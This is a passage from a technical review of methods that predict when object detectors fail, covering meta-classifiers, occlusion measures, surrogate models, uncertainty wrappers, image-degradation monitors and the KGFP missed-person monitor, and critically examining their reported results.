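Zhou and Jia aimed to find more people without changing the detector's weights. Faster R-CNN supplied up to 1,000 candidate boxes per image, some with scores as low as 0.005. A gradient-boosting model estimated whether each candidate had an IoU of at least 0.5 with a person. These estimates replaced the scores, and non-maximum suppression then chose the final boxes. Zhou and Jia set a threshold for each model on separate images, under the same limit on unmatched boxes.

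The test used 320 images containing 7,278 labelled people from CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes. Each row from the third onwards adds inputs to those in the row above it.

| Inputs | People matched | Unmatched boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None (detector's default output) | 5,708 | 1,464 |
| Score | 5,767 | 1,423 |
| Probabilities of all classes | 5,708 | 1,424 |
| Position, size and shape | 5,719 | 1,408 |
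| Context from the other detections | 5,994 | 1,504 |

The context consisted of three numbers: the candidate's largest IoU with any box in the detector's default output, that box's score, and the highest score among all default boxes that noticeably overlapped the candidate. Adding them yielded 275 more detected people but also 96 more unmatched boxes. Without them, class probabilities and geometry did slightly worse than the score alone.

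The surrogate's inputs are closest to those in the fourth row. They include the score, a class and the box's geometry, but nothing about other detections. They contain less information than that row's inputs, because the surrogate receives only the number of the predicted class, not the probabilities of the other classes. This suggests its inputs may be a problem, as well as its training target.

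The comparison is indirect, however, because Zhou and Jia used a different detector, looked only for people, and counted the people found instead of the errors flagged. Class should matter more when a detector has to tell 80 kinds of object apart. In the 2023 results for YOLOv3, which are closer to the surrogate's case, using the full set of class probabilities instead of the score raised AUROC from 0.907 to 0.938 on Pascal VOC but left it at about 0.83 on COCO.

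Context isn't enough on its own either. On another 319 CrowdHuman images, a model with only the score and the three context numbers matched 5,804 people, while the full model matched 6,004. A version of MetaDetect adapted to the same task matched 6,002. It used information about each candidate's neighbours instead of the detector's default output, so there seems to be more than one good way to supply what's missing. Both methods added about 6 ms to the 89 ms the detector took with ordinary processing.

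#### Gains and losses

Zhou and Jia also compared the full model with weighted box fusion, which merges overlapping boxes into one by averaging their positions, giving more weight to boxes with higher scores. On the 319 images, box fusion matched 5,848 people. The full model matched 156 more, the net result of 300 people whom only the full model found and 144 whom only box fusion found. The full model's total differed from the MetaDetect version's by only two people, but each found about 150 whom the other missed.

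A developer who replaced one method with another could therefore see better totals while the system began to miss people it used to find. The counts don't show whether those people had something in common, such as being half hidden behind others, in which case the totals would hide a new weakness.

The models also transferred unevenly to other images. Zhou and Jia applied the full model without retraining to 223 frames from seven street videos in MOT17, a dataset for tracking people. It matched 3,030 people, compared with 2,988 for box fusion, and had 221 fewer unmatched boxes. On 256 images from MIAP, a set of varied photographs of people, it matched 933. Box fusion matched 934 and the detector's default output matched 942, both with fewer unmatched boxes than the full model. The images, labelling rules and box shapes all differed from CrowdHuman, so the test doesn't identify the cause,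 but it shows that a second model trained on one source can be useless or slightly harmful on another.

### When there is no box to score

Occlusion can hide an object so well that the detector returns no box for it. *DiL* (Giloni, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of failure. Its measure, distinctive localization (DiL), assesses a whole image and doesn't estimate whether each box is correct.

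DiL is the fraction of an image's total saliency that lies outside all the boxes the detector returns. A saliency map shows how much each pixel contributed to the detector's internal estimate that objects are present. If the total saliency is 100 and 60 of it lies outside the boxes, DiL is 0.60. A high value suggests that an early stage of the detector responded to something that the final output left out.

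Averaged over eight detectors, DiL was 0.15 on ordinary COCO images, 0.54 on images with objects pasted over others, and 0.50 on computer-generated images of partly hidden objects. In a separate test with shop items, it rose from 0.09 to 0.39 when the researchers physically placed some items in front of others. These averages are consistent with occlusion raising DiL, but the clear and occluded images came from different collections, so occlusion may not be the only cause of the increase.

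The generated images were also unusually hard. According to the supplement to *DiL*, Giloni, Hofman and colleagues chose 100 images in which most detectors missed the hidden object. DiL may be lower for ordinary occlusion, where the detector often still returns a box. Clutter can also keep DiL low, because the saliency from a hidden pedestrian counts as explained if it lies inside the box around a parked car. Conversely, DiL is 1 for any image with no boxes, even if the road is empty, because all the saliency is outside a box.

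The supplement also tests whether methods that measure uncertainty in a detector's final boxes help with hidden objects. Faster R-CNN missed the target in 93% of the generated images. An ensemble missed it in 95%, a Bayesian method in 93% and dropout in 68%. Giloni and colleagues explain that occlusion can stop the detector from proposing an object early on, leaving these methods no box to assess.

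If the detector has produced a usable box but given it a low score, the object can sometimes still be recovered. Zhou and Jia did this by running a meta-classifier on candidate boxes before the score threshold removed them. Giloni and colleagues instead lowered the threshold when DiL was high, which raised recall on the generated images from 0.47 to 0.63 for two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN.

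If the detector produces no box for an object, a meta-classifier has no input that corresponds to that object. Suppose a street contains ten pedestrians, and the detector returns eight correct boxes and two wrong ones. A perfect meta-classifier would accept the eight correct boxes, flag the two wrong ones, and have an AUROC of 1, but it would give no warning about the two pedestrians the detector missed.

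## Can measured image and scene conditions predict when a detector will fail?

Meta-classifiers assess the boxes that a detector returns. Fog, distance and obstacles affect a detector even when it returns no box, so other auxiliary models use measurements of the scene or image as input. Some estimate the chance that the detector will fail on a particular object, and others only check whether the image as a whole looks normal.

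The usefulness of surrogate models depends on what a system can measure. Unlike a simulator, a car on a real street has to estimate how far away a pedestrian is and how much of them is hidden.

### Surrogates that receive the scene

In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) used scene conditions to speed up the testing of self-driving software. They wanted to test a planner, the software that decides when to steer and brake, over many hours of simulated traffic. Running a real detector on every frame was too slow, so they trained a small neural network to imitate it. The detectors they imitated use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, rather than a camera.

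In their first experiment, the researchers gave the surrogate each object's position, orientation, velocity, rate of turn, size and percentage of occlusion. They measured occlusion by simulating a low-resolution LiDAR and calculating the proportion of its rays that ended inside the object's box. The other values came directly from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

The surrogate learned to predict whether the real detector found each object and, if so, where it placed the object. When the detector misses an object, the training loss depends only on the predicted probability of detection. For a predicted probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln(0.2) = 1.61. If the detector had found the object, the loss would be −ln(0.8) = 0.22, plus a term that grows with the error in the predicted position.

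The spline surrogate of Impraimakis and colleagues also imitates a detector, but it starts from boxes that the detector has returned. Sadeghi and colleagues' surrogate starts from a list of real objects, so it imitates the detector's misses as well as its detections, and a low probability of detection predicts failure.

On test scenes, the PIXOR detector found 47.6% of the objects, and the surrogate's output contained 53.3%. The researchers then tested whether the surrogate matched PIXOR closely enough to reproduce the car's behaviour. In one scenario, the car follows a vehicle that suddenly changes lanes, revealing a parked car ahead.

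| What the planner received | Strongest braking (share of maximum) | Time of strongest braking |
|---|---|---|
| PIXOR's detections | 100% | 13.5 s |
| Neural surrogate | 100% | 13.5 s |
| Logistic regression on the same inputs | 52% | 15.8 s |
| True positions with random errors | 38% | 19.0 s |
| True positions | 9% | 19.9 s |

With perfect information, the car needed only gentle braking. Missed detections delayed its reaction, and random position errors couldn't reproduce that delay because they never made the car miss an object.

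A much longer driving test used another LiDAR detector, CenterPoint. The car had 60 collisions with other vehicles when it used the detector, 63 when it used the surrogate and 23 when it used true positions. The surrogate matched the detector less closely on other measures. The median time between collisions was 41 seconds with the detector and 63 seconds with the surrogate, and the car completed 82% of its routes with the detector and 94% with the surrogate. One reason for these differences is that the detector sometimes mistook street furniture for an obstacle, which disrupted the planner. The surrogate can't produce such false positives because it considers only real objects.

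These results suggest that a short description of the scene can predict many of a detector's misses. Sadeghi and colleagues didn't compare different combinations of inputs, so the contribution of occlusion alone is unknown. The surrogate also can't monitor a detector in a real car, because it needs a pedestrian's position to estimate the chance of a miss, and the car doesn't have that position if the detector has missed the pedestrian.

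### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is an auxiliary model that uses conditions a system can measure during operation to estimate the chance that an output is wrong. *Uncertainty wrappers for data-driven models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the idea, with traffic-sign recognition as the example.

To build a wrapper, developers first choose quality factors, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens, and a way to measure each one. A decision tree then splits labelled cases by those factors, for example first by whether rain is heavy and then by whether the object is more than 15 metres away. The splits are chosen to separate cases with high failure rates from cases with low ones, and the final groups are called leaves.

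A second set of labelled cases, not used to build the tree, provides the failure rate for each leaf. These cases must represent the conditions in which the system will operate. The wrapper outputs an upper bound on the rate because a leaf with few cases can look safer than it is.

The wrapper also checks whether the system is operating where its developers intended, for instance by comparing its GPS position with an approved area. In a traffic-sign example from Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, the wrapper receives a camera image, a GPS signal and a rain-sensor reading. The recognition model outputs a speed limit of 50, and the wrapper gives failure bounds of 0.2%, 1.7% or 100% in different cases. The 100% bound presumably represents a car outside the approved area, where the test data don't measure the failure rate.

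#### The bound on the failure rate

Suppose a leaf contains 500 independent cases and the detector handled all of them correctly. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 cases is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

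A test with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, the upper 95% confidence bound. If developers repeated the procedure many times, the bound would be at least as high as the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. With five failures in 500 cases, the bound would be about 2.1%.

Kläs and Jöckel's traffic-sign example uses a confidence level of 99.99%. At that level, 500 cases without a failure give an upper bound of 1.8% on the failure rate, and a bound of 0.2% would take about 4,600 such cases. These cases have to fall in the same leaf, so each question added to the tree increases the data developers need.

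The calculation also assumes the cases are independent. A camera recording 30 frames per second takes 500 frames in 17 seconds, and all of them may show the same pedestrian against the same wall. Counting them as 500 independent cases would make the bound far too low.

Even a valid bound describes the average failure rate in a leaf. Suppose a leaf for nearby pedestrians in daylight contains 900 people in plain view, of whom the detector misses 9, and 100 half-hidden people, of whom it misses 41. The failure rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, and the wrapper would give every pedestrian in the leaf a bound slightly above that. This bound is correct for the leaf as a whole but far too low for the half-hidden people, whose failure rate is 41%. The tree can separate the two groups only if occlusion is one of its quality factors.

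#### A test with simulated pedestrians

In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) did include occlusion. They drove a simulated car through a town in CARLA and ran YOLOv3 on images of pedestrians crossing the road. For each pedestrian, they recorded the distance, occlusion level and position in the image, along with the sun's position, cloud, rain, fog, wind and road wetness. They counted a detection as correct if its IoU was at least 0.25, which is more lenient than the usual 0.5.

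They built the tree from about 1.2 million cases, then used about 400,000 to set the bounds and another 400,000 to test them. The weather in those last two sets followed ten years of real observations. They kept each simulated drive within one of the two sets, so the test contained no near-copies of the cases used to set the bounds. But successive images within a drive still resemble each other, so the true confidence in the bounds may be lower than the stated 99.99%.

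The researchers evaluated the estimates with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted chance of failure and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Lower scores are better. For example, a prediction of 0.2 scores 0.04 if the detector succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Predicting the overall failure rate for every case would have scored 0.203. The decision tree scored 0.122, which is 40% lower.

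Measured conditions therefore contain considerable information about when this detector fails. The published scores don't separate the effect of occlusion from those of distance and weather. The study also didn't compare the wrapper with YOLOv3's own confidence, so it doesn't show how much information the conditions would provide beyond that confidence.

A decision tree's estimates can jump at a boundary. A pedestrian 14.9 metres away might get a much lower estimate than one 15.1 metres away, although the images are almost identical. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives, and only a random forest, which averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score (0.119) than the single tree. They still preferred the single tree in many cases, partly because the forest's estimates appeared much worse calibrated.

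That difference in calibration may come largely from how they measured it. The standard calculation groups cases with identical estimates and compares each estimate with the group's actual failure rate. A single tree puts thousands of cases in each group. A smoother model may give almost every case its own estimate, so a group can contain one case with a failure rate of either 0 or 1, which makes even a sensible estimate of 0.2 look badly wrong. If the researchers grouped cases this way, the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better calibrated. A single tree is still much easier to inspect, because each case follows one path through it.

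Later projects extended wrappers to other settings. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) adapted them to systems that combine successive predictions. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project with the automotive engineering firm IAV that applied a wrapper to an existing AI component. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) covers blood-cell analysis, where some quality factors describe groups of measurements from the same blood sample. A wrapper for a detector could likewise measure clutter by counting similar boxes near an object.

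### A monitor for degraded images

Becker and colleagues propose a monitor that needs no separate rain or light sensor. It uses the detector's internal features to measure how far an image lies from the clean images in the monitor's training data. The researchers call the arrangement of images that the monitor learns a degradation manifold.

The monitor takes features from several layers of the detector's backbone, the part of the network that first processes the image. Early layers respond to fine detail and later ones to larger structures, so their features can reflect different kinds of image damage. A small added network, the embedding head, combines these features into a list of numbers called an embedding. The monitor runs as a separate branch, so it doesn't change the detector's boxes.

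#### Training and scoring

To train the embedding head, the researchers degrade two different photographs with the same sequence of operations, such as motion blur followed by JPEG compression. The head learns to give the pair similar embeddings, even if one photograph shows a kitchen and the other a street, and to separate them from images degraded with other sequences. The researchers create harder comparisons by cropping the middle of a degraded image and enlarging it, which loses some resolution.

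The loss measures how well an image's partner stands out from the other images in the training batch. For each pair of images, the method calculates the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It divides the similarity by a fixed number called the temperature and takes the exponential. The loss is the negative logarithm of the partner's share of the sum of these exponentials.

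Suppose the temperature is 0.5, the partner has a similarity of 0.8, and two unrelated images have similarities of 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each similarity by the temperature and taking the exponential gives 4.95, 1.49 and 1.22, so the partner's share is 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. If training raises the partner's similarity to 0.9 and lowers the others to −0.2 and −0.3, the share rises to 0.83 and the loss falls to 0.18.

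Halfway through training, the method starts keeping a running average of the embeddings of clean images, called the prototype, to represent normal conditions. At run time, the alarm score is one minus the cosine similarity between a new image's embedding and the prototype. An embedding that points in the same direction as the prototype scores 0, and one at 60 degrees to it scores 0.5.

The alarm threshold comes from the scores of clean validation images, and could be the score that 5% of them exceed. With YOLOv10, the monitor adds 0.67 ms per image.

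#### Results on artificial damage

The monitor was tested on COCO images with a mix of corruptions from the common-corruption suite, which overlapped with the training corruptions but weren't identical to them. AUROC here measures how well each method separates degraded images from clean ones.

| Alarm score | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the top three boxes (RetinaNet) | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
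| Activation histograms of YOLOv10's features | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ARNIQA, a network trained to assess image quality | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| BRISQUE, a standard image-quality formula | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Classifier trained on clean and degraded images | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Degradation monitor (YOLOv10) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The monitor beat every alternative, including methods that look for any unusual pattern in the detector's features. Versions built on YOLOv9, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR also reached at least 0.96 at severity 5. The ordinary classifier came fairly close using the same features and the same kinds of degraded images, though it learned only to label each image clean or degraded. Much of the monitor's advantage over the other methods therefore seems to come from training on degraded images. The contrastive loss and its hard comparisons add another 3 to 7 percentage points.

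With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the monitor missed 26% of images at severity 1 and 9% at severity 5. Catching 95% of the images at severity 1 would have required flagging 57% of clean images.

The monitor's response to blur depended on the software that produced the blur. For Gaussian blur from the common-corruption suite, AUROC was above 0.99 even at severity 1. For Gaussian blur from an image-quality toolkit, it was 0.48 at level 1, 0.85 at level 3 and above 0.99 at level 5. The monitor did not detect the toolkit's mildest blur, which may not matter if the detector still performs well on those images.

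The alarm score doesn't reliably measure how badly an image is degraded, so a system can't use it to decide how much to slow down. For the suite's defocus blur, the average distance from the prototype tended to fall slightly as severity rose. Mild and severe defocus both triggered the alarm, although the detector's accuracy usually falls as defocus gets worse.

#### Other datasets and real weather

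Becker and colleagues applied the COCO-trained monitor unchanged to five other datasets, including KITTI's street photographs and images from drones and traffic cameras. AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 at severity 1 and from 0.97 to 0.998 at severity 5.

Each of these tests compared clean and degraded versions of one dataset, so they don't show whether a threshold set on COCO would work for KITTI. Clean images in one dataset could score higher than those in another. When the researchers pooled COCO with VisDrone's drone photographs, AUROC still ranged from 0.84 to 0.96, so any such difference was probably small. But they warn that a new camera may need a new threshold.

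Prediction was harder in real-world bad weather. Across three driving datasets, AUROC for heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog ranged from 0.64 to 0.91. Adding artificial weather effects to the training raised the range to 0.72–0.97. The gain varied widely. AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for heavy rain in the BDD dataset, but only from 0.69 to 0.72 for heavy snow in another dataset.

The researchers chose scenes with strong visible effects and removed some ambiguous rainy images by hand, so ordinary bad weather may be harder to recognise. For light snow, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81 when training included weather effects.

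#### Degraded images and wrong boxes

Becker and colleagues state that the monitor measures deviation from normal imaging conditions and does not estimate whether detections are correct, so none of these AUROC figures measures how well it identifies wrong boxes. A detector may easily find a bus that fills half of a blurred photograph, and it may make mistakes in a sharp one.

Across 24 types of image damage at five levels, the damage that the monitor separated more clearly from clean images also tended to reduce YOLOv10's mAP more, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The linear correlation was only 0.41, partly because AUROC, the measure of separation, can't rise much further once the monitor recognises nearly all the damaged images. These correlations describe whole test sets, not single images or boxes.

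The monitor also gives one score to the whole image. If the detector draws eight correct boxes and two wrong ones on a blurred photograph, all ten get the same score. The system can discard the image or slow the car, but it can't identify the two wrong boxes.

### Accepting or rejecting whole images

In 2023, Oksuz and colleagues proposed self-aware object detection, a task in which a detector must accept or reject each image and produce accurate boxes and calibrated scores for those it accepts. Their baseline uses the uncertainty of the three most confident boxes to decide whether to accept an image, and flags rejected images for human attention.

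For general photographs, the test uses 45,000 images with familiar objects, corrupted copies of them at severities 1, 3 and 5, and 110,000 images without familiar objects. Detectors have to accept the uncorrupted originals and the copies at severities 1 and 3, and should reject every image without familiar objects. They may reject the copies at severity 5 without penalty, since those may not contain enough visual information.

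These rules conflict with the goal of Becker and colleagues' degradation monitor. At the threshold that flags 5% of clean COCO images, the monitor flags 74% of images at severity 1 and 79% at severity 3. Oksuz and colleagues would count rejecting these images as a mistake. Their rule makes more sense for a system that rejects images outright, because a detector can still find many objects under mild blur. An early alarm is more useful if it only prompts someone to clean the lens.

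The overall score is the harmonic mean of three parts, which stays low if any one part is low. The parts are the quality of the accept-or-reject decisions, the quality of the boxes and scores on ordinary images, and their quality on corrupted images. For the best detector on general photographs, a version of Deformable DETR, these were 0.889, 0.417 and 0.296:

3 / (1/0.889 + 1/0.417 + 1/0.296) = 0.435

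The accept-or-reject decisions were much better than the detections themselves. With Faster R-CNN, average precision also fell as image-level uncertainty rose, so the decision score is somewhat related to accuracy. But this is again a relationship across groups of images, and the detector can make serious mistakes in an image it rightly accepts.

For example, the rules require the detector to accept a sharp photograph of a half-hidden pedestrian, because it contains familiar objects and no corruption. The pedestrian may not affect the decision score either. If three cars in the same street have confidence scores of 0.95, the average uncertainty of the three most confident boxes is 0.05 whether the pedestrian is in plain view, half hidden or missing from the output.

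### Measuring occlusion and clutter in the field

Blur changes fine detail across all or part of an image, so an image-quality monitor can detect it. Occlusion by an ordinary object need not cause such a change. For example, when a parked car blocks the view of a pedestrian, the car's edges are as sharp and its texture as natural as those in the rest of the photograph.

The degradation monitor's training also discourages it from responding to occlusion. It learns to give different scenes similar embeddings if their degradation is the same, and its clean prototype comes from COCO, where objects often overlap. The test conditions closest to occlusion were artificial. One covered parts of the image with plain coloured blocks, and the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.86 at the lowest level. Such blocks look far less natural than a parked car, so this result is weak evidence of how the monitor responds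 to ordinary occlusion.

| Auxiliary model | Input for blur | Input for occlusion | Input for clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and colleagues' surrogate | None | Percentage hidden, from the simulator | None, unless nearby objects hide the target |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Any blur measurement | Estimated percentage hidden | Number of similar objects nearby |
| Degradation monitor | Detector features for the whole image | None by design | None by design |
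| Top-three-box uncertainty | Only through those boxes' scores | Only through those boxes' scores | Only through those boxes' scores |

Uncertainty wrappers are the most adaptable of these methods because developers can choose the quality factors. One factor could be the degradation monitor's alarm score, which measures image quality. The wrapper's decision tree would group images by that score, and developers could then use labelled cases to estimate how often the detector fails in each group. None of these studies tests this combination.

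There is no simple sensor for occlusion as there is for rain, but overlapping bounding boxes could provide an estimate with little computation. If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the box of a nearer car covers its lower half, then an estimated 2,000 / 4,000 = 50% of the pedestrian is hidden. This works only if the detector finds the car and draws the pedestrian's box around the whole person, including the hidden part. It also misses occlusion by objects the detector has no class for, such as a wall or a large package.

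A car with LiDAR could estimate how much of an object is hidden by counting the laser points that fall on it. If a fully visible person 20 metres away usually returned 40 points and another person at the same distance returned 15, much of the second person would probably be hidden. A second camera model could estimate the visible fraction directly, but the same obstacle would block its view, and it might make the same mistake as the detector.

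Clutter is easier to approximate, since software can count boxes of the same class near an object. But in very crowded scenes, where the count matters most, the detector may miss some objects or draw one box around several, which makes the count unreliable.

Measurement errors also weaken the wrapper's bound. Suppose the detector fails on 1% of clearly visible pedestrians and 20% of heavily occluded ones, and a tree built from simulator data separates the two groups perfectly. In the field, an imperfect occlusion estimate puts some heavily occluded people in the "clearly visible" leaf, where they make up 10% of the cases. The leaf's true failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, nearly three times the simulated rate. Developers can avoid this error by setting the bounds with the same imperfect estimates the system will use on the road.

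These occlusion measurements all describe an object that the car has already located. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the car could still use the positions and heights of vehicles parked beside a crossing to estimate the area of pavement they hide. Developers could use that area as a quality factor and count every pedestrian missed near such crossings as a failure, including those the detector returned no box for.

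## Can a monitor warn that an object has been missed?

A missed object has no box to score, so a warning has to come from the image or from the detector's internal features. These features are grids of numbers that the detector's layers compute before it outputs boxes. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) identified five mechanisms by which Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet miss objects, each a failure of a specific component. The mechanisms behind the misses differed significantly between benchmark photographs and robotics data.

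Lowering the detector's score threshold would recover some missed objects without a second model. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) examined this for a traffic-sign detector. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of signs in ordinary images, 50% in artificial rain and 60% in artificial fog. To bring the rain and fog figures down to about 25%, the researchers had to accept every box the detector proposed.

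### Earlier predictors of missed objects

Rahman and colleagues instead searched the detector's features. When the detector missed a sign, its features usually still contained strong responses, some of them at the sign's position. Their method finds regions with a strong response but no box, and a classifier then separates missed signs from other patterns. At the setting that caught 80% of missed signs in Belgian street images, 90% of its alarms were correct. This fell to 89% in artificial rain and 77% in artificial fog.

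Each alarm has a location, so the system can re-examine that part of the image. But by the researchers' definition, the 80% covers only missed signs that produced a strong response. A sign hidden behind a lorry may not produce one, and then the classifier never receives it.

The same team then built a monitor for whole frames in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020). They trained it to recognise frames on which Faster R-CNN had unusually low accuracy, whether from missed objects, false positives or loose boxes. Its AUROC was 0.80–0.90 when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and 0.59–0.86 when they came from different ones.

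One of their baselines counted the boxes with a score above 0.5, on the assumption that crowded frames might be harder. On KITTI, its AUROC was 0.13 and 0.11 for two versions of the detector, so the ranking was almost completely reversed. Reversing it would have given 0.87 and 0.89, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for the trained monitor. A monitor that can't beat a box count hasn't learned much about the detector's failures, although the reversed count would have done much worse on the other driving dataset, at about 0.63.

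Frame-by-frame monitoring can raise false alarms, so the method in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) predicts mAP over a sliding window of images.

Other researchers tried to find individual missed objects without using the detector's features. The method in *Failing to Learn* (2017) looks for disagreement between a detector's outputs on two similar images, such as successive video frames. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* that an object missed in both images causes no disagreement.

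Yang and colleagues trained a network to draw boxes around the cars that the SSD detector had missed. Their network receives only the image, so it also works with a commercial detector whose internal features are inaccessible. It found 88% of the missed cars in its KITTI test images, and 82% of the boxes it drew were correct.

That result probably overstates how well the network would work on the road. SSD was trained on Pascal VOC's everyday photographs and the second network on KITTI's street scenes, so the second network may have succeeded partly by learning to detect KITTI cars better than SSD could. Every test image also contained at least one car that SSD had missed, so the 82% doesn't account for false alarms on images where SSD had found every car.

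Yang and colleagues also checked whether simple conditions could explain the misses. For two detectors, more than 28% of the missed objects met none of four conditions: being heavily occluded, cut off by the image's edge, at least 50 metres away, or at most 25 pixels high. An uncertainty wrapper that used only those conditions would have no specific basis for predicting these misses.

### How Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction works

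*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) proposes a monitor, KGFP, that compares a detector's features with those of a second, more general vision network. The paper tests KGFP with YOLOv8 and considers only people. An image counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses at least one person. A person is missed if no box with a score of at least 0.5 has a sufficient IoU with them. An image with one missed person out of 20 therefore gets the same label as an image whose only person is missed.

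The second network is DINO, which learned to represent images without human labels and summarises each image in 768 numbers. YOLOv8 supplies three grids of features, suited to small, medium and large objects. KGFP combines the three grids. It uses attention, a mechanism that learns which information to draw on, to relate parts of the image to each other and to DINO's summary.

Two small networks then turn the combined YOLOv8 features and the DINO summary into lists of 64 numbers each. KGFP treats these lists as directions and calculates the cosine similarity between them, s. Training pushes the two directions together for safe images and apart for unsafe ones, using

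predicted chance of a missed person = (1 − s) / 2

If s is 0.9, the predicted chance of a miss is 5%. If the detector missed someone in that image, the loss is −ln(0.05) = 3.0, and training widens the angle. Training doesn't change YOLOv8 or DINO.

The alarm sounds when s falls below 0.843, which corresponds to an angle above about 32 degrees, or a predicted chance above 8%. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted a monitor that would raise the alarm by default on meaningless input. Two random directions in 64 dimensions would trigger the alarm because they are almost at right angles, with a similarity typically within about 0.125 of zero. However, an unfamiliar photograph doesn't produce random directions, because both networks still process it in the ways they learned. KGFP therefore has to be tested on such photographs to see whether it flags them.

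### Results on familiar and unfamiliar images

On 2,693 COCO images, KGFP separated unsafe images from safe ones with an AUROC of 92.9%. Zimmermann and colleagues also used it to reject flagged images, then measured recall for people in the accepted ones. They repeated the test on COCO-O, a collection of images in six unfamiliar styles or conditions. The last column gives the best result among the other monitors they tested.

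| Images | Recall with no monitor | Recall in images KGFP accepted | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 33.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 15.4% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Average of the six COCO-O sets | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

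Among the images that KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 still missed 29% of the people in the bad-weather images and 88% in the tattoo images. KGFP clearly does not flag every unfamiliar image, although its AUROC on COCO-O still averaged 80.3%.

Zimmermann and colleagues write in their conclusion that KGFP achieves 85% recall on both familiar data and novel visual domains, but their results support that figure only for COCO.

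#### The 5% false positive rate

All these recall figures use a threshold set for a "5% false positive rate", but that term is ambiguous. Zimmermann and colleagues first call it a false-alarm rate, meaning that KGFP rejects 5% of safe images. But they later define a true positive as a correct prediction that an image is safe. A false positive would then be an unsafe image that KGFP accepts, which is a much more serious error.

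Their results fit only the first meaning. They treat the original recall of 64.3% as the result at a false positive rate of 0%. A gate that rejected no images would leave recall at 64.3% and raise no false alarms. If the rate instead counted unsafe images that the gate accepted, a rate of 0% would mean every accepted image was safe, and recall would be 100%.

The average recall across all false positive rates, reported as 90.4% on COCO, supports the same conclusion. Under the second meaning, recall would generally fall as the rate rose, because the gate would accept more unsafe images. Recall would already be 84.5% at a rate of 5%, so the average could hardly exceed 85%. The 5% must therefore refer to safe images that KGFP rejects. The paper does not report the share of unsafe images that KGFP catches at that setting.

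The 5% is also a target, not a rate measured on the test images. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold on held-out images from COCO's training set, which YOLOv8 had been trained on, and applied it unchanged to COCO-O. The share of safe images rejected there could be quite different.

### People in the rejected images

The share of people found rises from 64.3% to 84.5% because the second figure excludes everyone in the images KGFP rejects. KGFP never changes YOLOv8's boxes, so anyone missed in a rejected image is still missed. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the change as a 56.6% reduction in overlooked people, but this compares the 35.7% missed across all images with the 15.5% missed in the images KGFP accepts.

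A gate can also raise this kind of recall just by rejecting crowded images. Suppose a detector processes 90 images with one person each and finds 81 of them. It also processes ten images with ten people each, finds 40 of the 100, and misses at least one person in every image. Its overall recall is 121 / 190 = 64%. If a rule rejects every image with more than five people, recall on the remaining images is 81 / 90 = 90%. The rule raises no false alarms, since every image it rejects contains a miss, but it gives no warning about the nine people who were missed when alone.

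The labels also encourage this shortcut. If a detector finds each person with probability 0.9 and its errors are independent, an image with one person has a 10% chance of being unsafe. For an image with ten people, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. A monitor could therefore score well by estimating how many people are in the image, even if it learned nothing about why the detector misses them.

We can't tell how much of KGFP's result comes from recognising crowds, because none of the monitors it was compared with used the number of boxes or their confidence scores. There is some evidence that it does more than this. An ordinary classifier trained on DINO's summaries with the same labels reached a recall of only 69.1%, although those summaries probably contain some information about whether an image shows a crowd. But YOLOv8's detailed features should allow a much better estimate of the number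 of people, so KGFP still needs to be compared directly with a box count.

The published figures imply that at least two thirds of the people YOLOv8 missed were in images that KGFP rejected. The COCO test images contained 10,777 people, of whom YOLOv8 missed about 3,850. Recall in the accepted images was 84.5%, so even if those images contained every person YOLOv8 found, they contained at most 1,270 of the people it missed.

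KGFP could therefore be useful if a rejected image leads to a safe response, such as slowing down or calling an operator. How practical it is depends on how many images it rejects, which Zimmermann and colleagues don't report. A car that slowed down for half of all frames would be much less practical than one that slowed down for 10%.

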